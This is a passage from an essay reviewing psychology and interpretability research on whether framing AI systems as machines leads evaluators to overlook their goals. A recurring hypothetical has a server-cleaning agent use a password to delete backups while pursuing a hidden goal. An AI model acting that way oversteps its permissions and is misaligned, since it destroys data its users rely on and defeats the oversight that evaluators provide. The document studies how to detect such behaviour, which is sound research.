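AI systems also start with much lower ratings than people do. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 from 0 to 100, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. One of the two agency questions asked how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals", and the other asked about self-control. The two experience questions asked about pain and pleasure.

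| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 |
| Highest-rated AI | 39.42 (Cicero) | 16.87 (Jennie) |
| Lowest-rated AI | 21.85 (Jennie) | 4.86 (Roomba) |
| Lowest-rated entity | 4.01 (rock) | 3.64 (plate) |

Cicero plays the strategy game Diplomacy, Jennie is a robot puppy and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner. Describing Roomba as a machine can't lower its rating for experience much, because participants already placed it only about one point above a plate.

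Agency ratings have more room to fall. The half-point difference between the factory worker and the artisan would be about 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and even Jennie's rating could drop that far and stay well above the rock's. But the drop might be proportional. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the factory worker's agency rating was about 12% lower than the artisan's. The same percentage drop would be about 3 to 5 points for the AI systems in the survey, which an experiment could easily miss. So low starting ratings are a strong reason to doubt that perceived feelings would fall, but a weaker reason to doubt that perceived goals would.

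Participants read that AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks autonomously, can "achieve complex goals by breaking down instructions into subtasks". They gave it slightly more agency than ChatGPT, about as much as a chicken and less than an ant. Ladak and colleagues averaged the two agency questions, so the one about self-control may have lowered the score. Still, it seems that people can read that a system achieves complex goals and give it a low agency rating. Participants also gave a corporation high agency and low experience, so they don't have to think something has feelings to credit it with plans.

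Brief descriptions may matter less once people see what a system does. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its responses to three short prompts, while an evaluator has a whole log to read. Newer agents can do much more than most of the systems in the survey, so they may start with higher agency ratings, which would leave a machine framing more room to lower them.

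### What a fall in attributions means

Suppose a machine framing does lead evaluators to attribute goals to fewer AI systems. For people, such a drop would clearly be a mistake, because all people have goals and every attribution given up would have been correct. Imagine that observers recognize goals in 90 out of 100 people. If they start to think of those people as machines and then recognize goals in only 80, they have missed 10 more people who have goals.

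Now imagine 100 AI systems, of which 30 have the goal that evaluators are looking for, such as getting rid of backups. Evaluators given an intentional framing attribute the goal to 50 systems, while evaluators given a machine framing attribute it to 40. The fall is again 10, but it could have quite different causes:

| | Correct attributions | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
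| Intentional framing | 28 | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Machine framing, if it removes only false alarms | 28 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Machine framing, if it removes only correct attributions | 18 | 22 | 12 | 34 |

If we know only that attributions fell from 50 to 40, we can't tell whether the evaluators now make 10 fewer errors, 10 more, or some number in between. For example, if the framing removed a fifth of the correct attributions and a fifth of the false alarms, evaluators would on average make 5.6 more misses and 4.4 fewer false alarms, for a total of only 1.2 more errors.

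Which of these happens depends on how the framing changes the evaluators' work. If it makes them demand more evidence before they attribute a goal, they would drop their least-supported attributions first, and most of those would be false alarms if the logs are informative. If it makes them skim the passages where a goal would show up, they would also make fewer correct attributions.

The same ambiguity can arise with people. Everyone knows that a factory worker has goals, but not whether the worker is trying to slow the line. If observers suspected workers of sabotage less often, they might be missing real saboteurs or accusing fewer innocent people. The low ratings in the human studies look like errors because practically every adult has the capacities being rated. Evaluators of AI systems usually want to know whether a system has a particular goal, and attributing that goal less often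 isn't an error in itself. The third premise, that machine framings reduce the goals people attribute to AI as they do with people, could therefore be true even if the fourth premise, that this produces misses, is false.

### The minds of animals that people eat

Animals are a useful intermediate case. Most people think a cow has a mind, but they disagree about how much of one, and a cow can't tell them. Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan (2023), in *Inhuman animals*, acknowledge that people can't literally dehumanize animals, which aren't human, but argue that people deny mind to farmed animals through a similar process. If this is right, the process doesn't need a human target, which gives some support to the third premise.

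In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat. Those who ate the beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced, though only indirectly, the mental states that participants attributed to the cow. These were the states a cow needs in order to suffer, so the result concerns suffering rather than goals.

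The focus on suffering fits these psychologists' explanation. People enjoy meat but dislike harming animals, and they can relieve the conflict by deciding that the animals don't suffer much. Bratanova (2011) explains that people base their moral concern on whether something can suffer, so deciding that a cow doesn't want to reach the next field would relieve the conflict much less.

Later experiments averaged ratings of goals with ratings of other mental capacities. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, had 66 meat-eating students rate a cow and a sheep on 15 mental capacities. The students read that one animal would move to another paddock and eat grass, and the other would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the animal bound for the abattoir. Jacobs, Wang and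 colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this experiment with 959 meat-eaters and found a slightly smaller gap, 4.81 against 4.66, or 0.30 standard deviations.

The effect on the average is therefore small but fairly well established. The effect on ratings of goals is unclear, because the average covers 15 capacities, including pain, fear, hunger and hearing as well as "planning" and "goals". In the original experiment, the average would have fallen by the same 0.22 if ratings for planning and goals had not changed and the other 13 had each fallen by about 0.25.

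### Whether people need a motive to deny a mind

Meat-eaters have a motive for denying that animals have minds, while evaluators reading a log may not. The third experiment by Bastian and colleagues is directly relevant to this difference. Students rated either a cow or a sheep, then wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast beef or lamb and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others an apple. They then rated the other animal.

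The average rating of the animal's mind fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among the students who expected meat, but barely changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 to 4.38). Both groups had thought about animals as a product while writing the essay, so Bastian and colleagues concluded that people denied animals minds when they were about to eat the meat, and that thinking about the animals' instrumental use was not enough to make them do so.

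This is a problem for the prediction about AI, because an evaluator who reads a machine framing has only the description and nothing equivalent to the meal. The result comes from one experiment, with 120 students in the final analysis, and Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it. "Goals" had also been dropped from the questionnaire, although "intending" and "reasoning" had been added. Still, of all the animal studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of the description from that of the motive, and the description alone had almost no effect.

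Other research suggests that the motive need not be so immediate. Gradidge and colleagues describe a study that introduced participants to an unfamiliar animal, Bennett's tree kangaroo. Participants who read that other people hunt it for meat attributed less mind to it than participants who read only that it was wildlife, even though they weren't going to eat it themselves. However, people who eat other animals may still prefer to think that hunted animals have simple minds, so the study doesn't show that the effect occurs without any motive.

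People who build or study AI can have motives to attribute too few goals to it or too many. A developer about to release a product has a reason not to find a hidden goal, because finding one would delay the release. A safety researcher may hope to find one because it would make an interesting result, and a sales team might want customers to believe that the agent has a strong sense of purpose. The size of any framing effect could therefore depend on who employs the evaluator, and an experiment on volunteers with nothing at stake could underestimate the effect on a developer's own staff.

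Motives can also determine what evidence people look at. Gradidge and colleagues report that people avoid information that might lead them to attribute more mind to farmed animals, but don't avoid such information about other animals. An evaluator who wants to approve a system might similarly leave part of the log unread. In another of their studies, participants who saw compelling evidence that pigs are intelligent and sociable believed it and credited pigs with more mind, so evidence can apparently correct a low opinion of a mind if people read it.

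Fear may have the opposite effect. According to Gradidge and colleagues, people attribute more competence to threatening animals. An evaluator who considers an AI agent dangerous might therefore overestimate its ability to plan, even after reading that it is only a program.

### Anthropodenial and the choice of a default

Professional observers of animals resemble evaluators more than diners do, and they have long argued about whether their methods make them overlook animal minds. *How to Study Animal Minds* (Andrews, 2020) describes how comparative psychologists learn to guard against bias by avoiding anthropomorphism and following Morgan's Canon, a rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental capacity when a lower one would do. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought such caution could go too far, and he coined the word *anthropodenial* for refusing to recognize humanlike characteristics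 in other animals.

Philosophers also use the term *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for cutting out the human. As *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* explains, it can mean withholding human qualities from animals without a sound reason, a cognitive bias toward doing so, or a statistical method that starts by assuming the qualities are absent. A researcher who is very fond of animals can still follow such a method. Likewise, an evaluator could overlook an agent's goals because of a professional rule about evidence, without anything like dehumanization.

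Andrews and Huss observe in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that researchers generally adopt the null hypothesis that an animal lacks the property they are testing for. Researchers keep a null hypothesis unless the data give them enough reason to reject it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and failing to reject a false one is a false negative. Psychologists usually prefer to risk false negatives, so when the null hypothesis is that an animal lacks a mental capacity, they are more willing to overlook a real capacity than to attribute one the animal doesn't have.

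Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, accept that researchers are sometimes biased toward denying human qualities to animals, but deny that proper use of the statistical method produces this bias. They argue that a preference for false negatives can't justify a preference for denying these qualities. If the null hypothesis were that an animal has a capacity, a false positive would be wrongly concluding that it doesn't, and the same caution would favor attributing the capacity. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, make a related objection to researchers who call a hypothesis the "null" because it is simple and then accept it until someone refutes it.

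An evaluator who assumes by default that the server-cleaning agent has no hidden goal therefore needs some other reason to do so, such as that hidden goals are rare or that false alarms do a lot of harm. In the example where the machine framing removed a fifth of the correct attributions and a fifth of the false alarms, evaluators had 5.6 more misses and 4.4 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a miss is less than about four-fifths as bad as a false alarm, and an evaluator deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's backups would probably consider a miss much worse than that.

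## Weighing the framing experiments on robots and language models

Several research groups have changed how people think about a machine and then measured how much of a mind those people see in it. Their experiments bear directly on the third premise, unlike findings about factory workers or cows. But almost all of them rely on ratings, which are better evidence of what people think of a machine than of whether they overlook its goals.

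### Videos about language models

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos about language models or no video at all. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator and a similar passage on how models learn from data. The machine video explained that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The tool video covered uses and gave tips on getting better answers. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend, and ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings".

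Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and getting hungry, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The machine video fairly closely matches the briefing that called the server-cleaning agent "a program that outputs likely next steps". If machine framings lower the mind people attribute to AI, people who saw the machine video should have given lower ratings than people who saw no video.

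They didn't, or at least not by enough to measure. Companion viewers gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else, and the researchers found no effect of the machine or tool video on these ratings. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier report on the same 470 people, give the average for each group:

| Average rating | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
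|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capacities | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |
| Body | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Heart | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |

(The overall averages are higher here because each report takes the mean of three category averages, and the two reports sort the capacities into different categories. The earlier one follows the body, heart and mind clusters of Weisman and colleagues.)

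The machine group's overall average was 0.09 below that of the group with no video. Each average has a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.28 to 0.10, and a small drop remains possible. For the mind category, which includes "working toward a goal", the interval is about −0.26 to 0.18. This excludes a drop as large as the half-point difference in agency between the factory worker and the artisan, which was also measured on a seven-point scale.

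Machine viewers and companion viewers differed by 0.57, and 0.48 of that came from the companion video raising the ratings above those of the group with no video. Without the no-video group, researchers would still have found a large gap and could easily have concluded that thinking of language models as machines makes people see less of a mind in them.

### Why the machine video changed so little

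Perhaps people already think of language models as machines, so they learned nothing that mattered from the video. This fits the averages, because only the video with an unfamiliar message had much effect. Hardly anyone in the sample had experience of AI companions, and only 12 of the 470 had ever used Replika, one of the best-known companion apps.

However, the machine video did affect its viewers in other ways. They were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get language models to do what they want (5.15 against 4.70), and they felt more positive about the technology (4.98 against 4.48). So they had taken the video in, even though their ratings of mind barely changed. Those ratings may already have been too low to fall much further. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the machine video to people who have used a companion app for months, since their ratings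 should start higher.

Another possibility is that the ratings were already too low to drop much. This is plausible for the body category, which includes "having intentions" and "having desires". People who saw no video gave it an average of 1.63, only 0.63 above the lowest possible rating. The machine group's average was 0.17 lower, about a quarter of that distance, though a difference of that size could well be chance. "Having intentions" had more room to fall than the rest, because people who saw no video rated it highest of the category's 15 capacities. Chen and colleagues averaged it with four similar capacities, such as having free will and holding beliefs, and the result across all groups was still only 2.14.

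The explanation fails for goals. Among people who saw no video, "working toward a goal" ranked sixth of the 13 capacities in the mind category, which averaged 4.58. The machine video could have lowered those ratings by several points, but it lowered the category average by only 0.04. People seem willing to say that a language model works toward goals while doubting that it has intentions.

The video may also have been less mechanical than intended. Its script describes a stage of "context understanding" and explains that a mechanism called attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues in the text. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities that viewers later rated. The script also never denies that language models have goals or intentions. It only describes how they produce text, whereas the companion script states outright that language models understand people.

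Chen and colleagues checked whether companion viewers were just repeating what they had heard. The companion video mentions five of the capacities, and its viewers also gave higher ratings on the other 35 (3.05, against 2.66 with no video). Chen and colleagues cite "having intentions" as an example of a capacity that viewers rated higher even though the video didn't mention it. But the script likens a language model to a friend who "wants to know you even better", which comes close to saying that it has intentions.

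The choice of participants explains less of the result than it may seem to. The researchers excluded people who had programming experience, had studied or worked in computing, or claimed more than basic knowledge of AI, so we should be cautious about applying the result to professional evaluators. But people who know little about language models have the most to learn from a video on next-word prediction, so the video should have changed their ratings more than anyone's. Engineers would have learned almost nothing from it. A machine briefing might still affect them by reminding them of a way of explaining things that they already use at work, but we can't test that with an experiment on novices.

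The most important limitation for the prediction is that participants rated language models in general and had no behavior to interpret. Someone can believe that language models are fairly good at working toward goals and still read a particular log as a series of glitches. A machine framing could change how people interpret ambiguous behavior without changing their general beliefs, and this experiment would not have detected that.

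Stone (2025) reports a similar null result in the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*. In a study of 529 people, Stone varied whether a news story used anthropomorphic or computational metaphors, and the framing had no effect on the mind people attributed to language models. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on Stone's Thinking factor. These ratings were far more generous than those in the 26-entity survey, where AgentGPT scored below an ant for agency, so they were probably high enough for a computational metaphor to lower them.

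Stone's anthropomorphic story didn't raise the ratings either, though the companion video did. A journalist's choice of metaphor is a much weaker influence than several minutes of video about a caring friend, and it is probably closer to a one-sentence briefing. If so, the two briefings in the server example may have little effect on what evaluators think of AI systems in general.

People may be more easily influenced by statements about the particular system they are using. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had people use the same chatbot after hearing that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. They found that such statements can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Because everyone used the same chatbot, some participants must have heard something false about its motives,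 and it still affected their impressions. But how trustworthy a chatbot seems to users is weak evidence of whether they would notice what it was trying to do.

### Catching a model's contradictions

In a follow-up experiment in August 2025, Chen and colleagues gave participants a language model's output to judge. The 604 new participants watched one of the same videos or none, and answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses gave the wrong one, and half contradicted themselves, whether or not the answer was right. In one response, Theta wrote that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and that tour companies take divers to see it.

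The researchers generated most of these contradictory responses by asking GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would catch but a skimmer would miss. The experiment loosely resembles one with planted goals, because the researchers knew exactly what there was to find.

The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. Contradictions did, and they mattered most to machine viewers:

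| Agreement with Theta | All participants | Machine viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent responses | 85% | 87% |
| Contradictory responses | 62% | 57% |

Machine viewers agreed with Theta's consistent responses about as often as everyone else, so they weren't more suspicious of it in general. They seem either to have noticed more of the contradictions or to have taken them more seriously. If anything, they read more carefully than the other participants, which counts against the idea that a machine framing could produce misses by making evaluators read less carefully.

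However, evaluators might not be as careful about goals. A contradiction is a fault, and people expect faults from a machine. An evaluator given the machine framing may read the server log very attentively and still record the use of the password as a malfunction.

Extra caution also doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them indiscriminately would have introduced as many errors as it corrected. Overall, participants were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself. This is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, probably because the questions were chosen to have surprising answers and Theta was wrong half the time.

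The follow-up also repeated the main result on a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video again raised ratings, and the effect of the machine video did not differ reliably from its effect nine months earlier. Some participants rated the capacities only after working with Theta. Among companion viewers, this reduced the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, from 5.83 to 5.41.

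This gives some support to the idea that a description matters less once people have seen what a system does. But ratings also fell among tool viewers, from 5.33 to 4.79, and Theta was unusually unreliable. Participants may have thought less of language models after seeing one get half its answers wrong.

### Changing the words in a story about a robot

Some framing experiments use videos or news stories that describe a whole technology. Others vary the description of a single act, which is closer to what happens when someone briefs an evaluator on a log.

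In the first of three experiments in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested whether the way a robot is described changes how people judge it. They had 125 people read about an elderly man who trips while walking with a caregiver robot. In some versions the robot attacks him, and in others it fails to support him. Each version had two wordings, one describing only what the robot did and the other also describing its internal states. The wording had no significant effect on how much of a mind people attributed to the robot (p = .101) or on how intentional they thought its behavior was (p = .673). The researchers calculated that they needed 128 participants to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

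*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments in which participants read about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described mental states, participants judged a human's action more intentional if its consequences were bad. They judged a robot's action equally intentional either way, but held the robot more responsible for bad consequences.

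The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility. This reversed the pattern, and participants now thought that both robots and humans had acted more intentionally when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when nothing in a story points to a guilty mind.

If the researchers are right, this is some of the better support for the prediction. An evaluator who reads an account of the server incident with no mental-state words might charitably assume that the backup was lost by accident. But the reversal happened for humans as well as robots, so it doesn't seem to depend on thinking of the target as a machine. The researchers also changed two things at once, so we can't be sure that the missing descriptions caused the reversal. And they compared good consequences with bad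 ones, which doesn't establish that people see less intention overall when a story leaves out mental states.

A further difficulty with any experiment of this kind is that the framing may also give people evidence. Suppose one version of a story states that a robot knew a man would fall, and another version doesn't. If people who read the first version see more intention in what the robot did, they may be responding sensibly to that extra fact. People who read the other version haven't overlooked anything, because nobody told them what the robot knew. The difference would count as an effect of framing only if both groups had the same facts.

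### Harmful robots and intentional acts

Swiderska and Küster mainly wanted to know whether people see less of a mind in a robot that does harm, as Khamitov and colleagues had found for human wrongdoers. In the first experiment, participants attributed less agency to a robot that attacked a man than to one that failed to help him. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a robot threatening the man with a club, reaching out to him or not responding, and the differences in agency were not significant. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran over and knelt beside him as he fell. They again attributed less agency to the attackers.

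The size of that last effect didn't differ significantly between robots and humans. This supports the third premise in a general way, because something that lowers perceived agency in people also lowered it in machines. But the cause here was harm, so the experiment doesn't show that describing a robot mechanically would do the same.

Participants in the animation experiment also rated the robot almost as high as the human for agency (4.35 against 4.50), although they rated it far lower for the ability to feel (2.91 against 5.32). In the 26-entity survey, by contrast, people rated adult humans far above every AI system for agency. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but people may care less about what kind of thing they are watching once they have seen it do something.

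The most useful result is that people rated harmful acts as more intentional than helpful ones. In the picture experiment, they rated the robot's behavior 5.89 for intention on a seven-point scale when it threatened the man, 4.71 when it reached out to him, and 4.92 when it did nothing. In the animation experiment, kicking the man scored 6.30 and running to help him 4.52, with no significant difference between robots and humans. Yet the same participants had attributed less agency to the attackers, meaning less ability to plan and control their actions.

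Swiderska and Küster note that perceived intention seemed separate from the related mental capacities, even though researchers usually count it as part of agency. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that a drop in perceived mind leads evaluators to overlook goals, because here perceived agency fell while recognition of the purpose behind the act, if anything, rose. But the purpose of a kick is very easy to see, and a low opinion of a robot's mind could still make people slower to notice a goal that takes several steps to work out. The first experiment gives some reason to think so, since participants who had only a written story to go on rated even the attack just 2.86 out of 7 for intentionality.

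### Telling people who is in control

An intentional framing often includes the claim that a system decides for itself. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) expected this claim to make a robot seem more human. They told 99 students either that a robot had artificial intelligence and acted autonomously or that a person in another room controlled it. The students then watched a video of the robot demonstrating some of its abilities and chatting with someone about college football.

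The result was the reverse of what the researchers expected. Students were more willing to apply human social adjectives, both pleasant ("friendly") and unpleasant ("rude"), to the robot they thought was under remote control (p = .02). The difference was in the same direction but not significant for personality adjectives such as "persistent" and "organized", which come somewhat closer to describing the pursuit of a goal. Students also ranked traits by how well they fitted the robot, and what they had been told about its control had no significant effect on these rankings. None of the measures asked about goals or intentions, and with so many comparisons, one result at p = .02 is fairly weak evidence.

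Crowell and colleagues suspect that the students saw a friendly conversation, believed a person was operating the robot, and called the robot friendly because that person was. If this is right, ratings of a machine can partly be ratings of the person believed to be operating it.

Evaluators of AI systems could make the same substitution, with greater consequences. An evaluator who thinks of the server-cleaning agent as a mere program may see from the log that it persistently tried to delete a backup, but conclude that the user wanted the backup gone. The evaluator has found the goal but attributed it to the wrong party. If asked on a form whether the system has an objective of its own, the evaluator would wrongly answer no, despite having noticed the purposeful behavior. An experiment would not detect this error if its only question was whether the behavior was goal-directed, because the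 evaluator would answer that correctly.

### Choosing between two descriptions of a robot

The *InStance Test* measures how far people take Dennett's intentional stance toward a robot. Each of its 34 scenarios is a sequence of three pictures of a humanoid robot called iCub, with one mechanistic and one mentalistic description. In one scenario, the mechanistic description is that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, and the mentalistic description is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball.

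*Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) used these scenarios to test which kind of description comes more easily. In the first experiment, 79 people saw a scenario with one description, then read the other and decided whether to switch to it. They switched about 0.37 seconds faster from a mechanistic description to a mentalistic one than the other way around.

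In the remaining experiments, participants also had to memorize a pattern of black and white squares in each trial. When they had to hold a complicated pattern in mind throughout, they made mentalistic choices about 0.2 seconds faster than mechanistic ones. With a simple pattern, the difference was not significant. Presenting the pattern after the pictures had no significant effect. The gap was about 0.4 seconds when participants saw a complicated pattern before the pictures and were tested on it before they chose a description.

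Spatola and colleagues conclude that people interpret a robot's actions in terms of mental states by default, and that interpreting them mechanistically takes spare attention. On this account, a machine framing works against an evaluator's first reaction, so evaluators who are tired or in a hurry should tend to go back to seeing goals despite the framing. The framing would then have the most effect on evaluators with plenty of time, who are also the most likely to find whatever evidence the log contains.

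This is a reason to expect fewer misses than the prediction implies, but relying on it has several problems. The experiments concern how fast people chose, and what they chose hardly changed. A complicated pattern made mentalistic choices significantly more common only in the last experiment, by about five percentage points, and a second analysis that combined speed with choice found no significant effect there. Participants also chose the descriptions themselves, so they may have picked mentalistic ones mostly for scenarios where the choice was easy, and easy choices are fast. Finally, iCub has a face, arms and hands, and the pictures often show it with people. A server log has far fewer of the cues that might automatically trigger a social interpretation.

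### Roboticists and psychotherapists

The InStance Test also provides some evidence about the fifth premise, which concerns trained professionals. Roselli and colleagues gave it to 12 roboticists and 14 psychotherapists. Scores run from 0 (always fully preferring the mechanistic description) to 100 (always fully preferring the mentalistic one). The roboticists averaged 36.7 and the psychotherapists 51.9.

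The test has no correct answers, so this result does not show that people who work with machines become blind to the machines' goals. In the scenario with the ball, if iCub's software only followed the movement of hands, the mechanistic description is better, and a psychotherapist who prefers the mentalistic one is seeing something that isn't there. If the software worked out which object the girl wanted and used that to decide what to do, the mentalistic description has a good claim to be true, and a roboticist who rejects it has missed something. Both descriptions could also be true at once, as they could be of a person.

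The scores measure which descriptions the two groups prefer, so a gap of 15 points could mean that roboticists miss goals, that psychotherapists imagine them, or that neither group is wrong. Like Dennett's repairman with the chess computer, people who build robots have practical reasons to prefer descriptions in terms of sensors and movements. The roboticists' average was also well above zero, so they hadn't rejected every mentalistic description.

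Even the cause of the difference is uncertain. The two groups differed in sex and age as well as profession, and there is little hope of separating these influences with only 26 people. Training might have changed how the roboticists think, or people who like mechanical explanations may be more likely to go into robotics. Only the first would give an employer reason to worry about how professional training affects its evaluators. The study compared groups of observers without varying what they read about the robot, so we can't tell from it whether a machine framing would have affected the two groups differently.

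No participant in these experiments had to identify a goal that the researchers knew a system had. The questions involving Theta had correct answers, but they were about diving and jellyfish, and the researchers did not ask participants what Theta was trying to do.

| Study | What differed between groups or conditions | Effect on perceived agency or intention | Was accuracy scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
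| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Machine, tool or companion video, or none | Companion video raised ratings of mind; no reliable effect of the other two | No |
| Chen and colleagues, follow-up | The same videos, with ratings given before or after the questions answered with Theta's help | Same pattern as before | Yes, for factual answers only |
| Stone | Anthropomorphic or computational metaphors in a news story | None on ratings of mind | No |
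| *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* | Good or bad consequences, with and without descriptions of mental states | Without them, actions with good consequences seemed more intentional than those with bad ones | No |
| Swiderska and Küster, wording | Story with or without the robot's internal states | None significant | No |
| Swiderska and Küster, harm | Harmful behavior or a less harmful alternative | Lower agency in two of three experiments; more intentional acts in two of three | No |
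| Crowell and colleagues | Robot said to be autonomous or under remote control | Not measured; more human social traits under remote control | No |
| Spatola and colleagues | Order of descriptions, or difficulty of a memory task | Mentalistic descriptions chosen faster, but hardly more often | Only for the memory task |
| Roselli and colleagues | Roboticists or psychotherapists | Psychotherapists leaned more toward mentalistic descriptions | No |

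## Finding where a machine description could change a professional evaluation

The fifth premise is that describing a system as a machine affects trained evaluators, who have logs to read and a professional reason to look for goals. They also work under rules that students rating a factory worker did not have. Roboticists may prefer mechanistic descriptions of a robot more than psychotherapists do, but that preference would make an evaluator miss a goal only if the rules didn't prevent it. One way to judge the premise is to follow an evaluation from start to finish and look for points where this could happen.

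Machine framing can give an evaluator a mechanistic attitude, a readiness to accept any explanation that leaves out goals. This attitude is different from mechanistic analysis, which is a method of tracing how the parts of a system produce its output. Someone who used that method on the server-cleaning agent might find an internal representation of the backups that drives its choice of commands. That explanation would be entirely mechanical and also good evidence of a goal.

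### Choosing which hypotheses to test

An evaluation starts with a list of possible explanations, and evaluators are unlikely to test for a goal that isn't on it. Someone who has read that the agent is "a program that outputs likely next steps" might list a misread instruction, a fault in the permission system and an imitation of a script in the training text. Each could explain why the agent used the password, but none would prompt a test of whether it is trying to get rid of backups. Evaluators usually guard against this by writing down at least one explanation that involves a goal and one that doesn't, along with what each predicts, before anyone opens the log.

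Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which professionals expected the wrong result. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line, so they expected to find two parallel paths leading to the last word, one for meaning and one for rhyme. They wrote that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

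A line that rhymes fits both hypotheses, so the researchers examined the model's internal activity. They found that the model represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a further test in which the researchers injected a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

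TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the finding contradicted a common view of language models as sophisticated autocomplete. That view is close to a machine framing, and the researchers' guess fits it. The case shows that experts can wrongly expect a model not to plan, but it doesn't show that a framing caused that expectation. Language models learn by predicting one word at a time, which is a good reason to expect improvisation.

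The researchers' expectation didn't make them miss the planning, because they used a method that could prove them wrong. But Anthropic estimated that understanding the model's processing with this method took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and an evaluator with a long log may have no access to the model's internals at all. We also can't infer from one famous correction how often such corrections happen, because a team that expected no planning and checked only that the lines rhymed would have had no discovery to publish.

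For many other models, the original guess would have been roughly right. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead. They count it as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Jacopin tested four small models and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Swapping in the internal state from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he made no swap. He treats this as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The answer seems to depend partly on how researchers define and measure planning.

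Mechanistic analysis can also mislead in the other direction. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models and found that, at the line break, the largest model in each carried information about the coming rhyme. But when they replaced the internal state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B responded much, switching to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. An analyst who stopped before this intervention would have credited the other models with a plan they weren't using.

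### Building the scenarios

Goal-directed behavior adjusts when circumstances change, so a scenario that never changes is unlikely to reveal it. An evaluator who thinks of the agent as a program might run the same cleanup task a thousand times and report an error rate. This is a sensible way to measure reliability, but it can't distinguish a persistent glitch from an objective. To tell them apart, the evaluator could give the server so much free space that tidying no longer requires deleting anything, or block the route the agent used last time. If the agent still finds a way to delete the backups, a quirk in how it handles error messages becomes a poor explanation.

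*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this approach to an agent that moves through a grid toward a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the agent's performance. But when the researchers added a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They could detect this attraction only because they had varied what was in the grid.

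The same experiments show how a lack of ability can look like a lack of a goal. The agent chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls, although its goal was the same throughout. An evaluator who already doubts that machines have goals might take such failures as confirmation. Testing the agent on an easier version of the same task limits this error, since an agent that reaches the goal square in a small grid is probably still trying to reach it in a large one.

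### Reading and grading the transcripts

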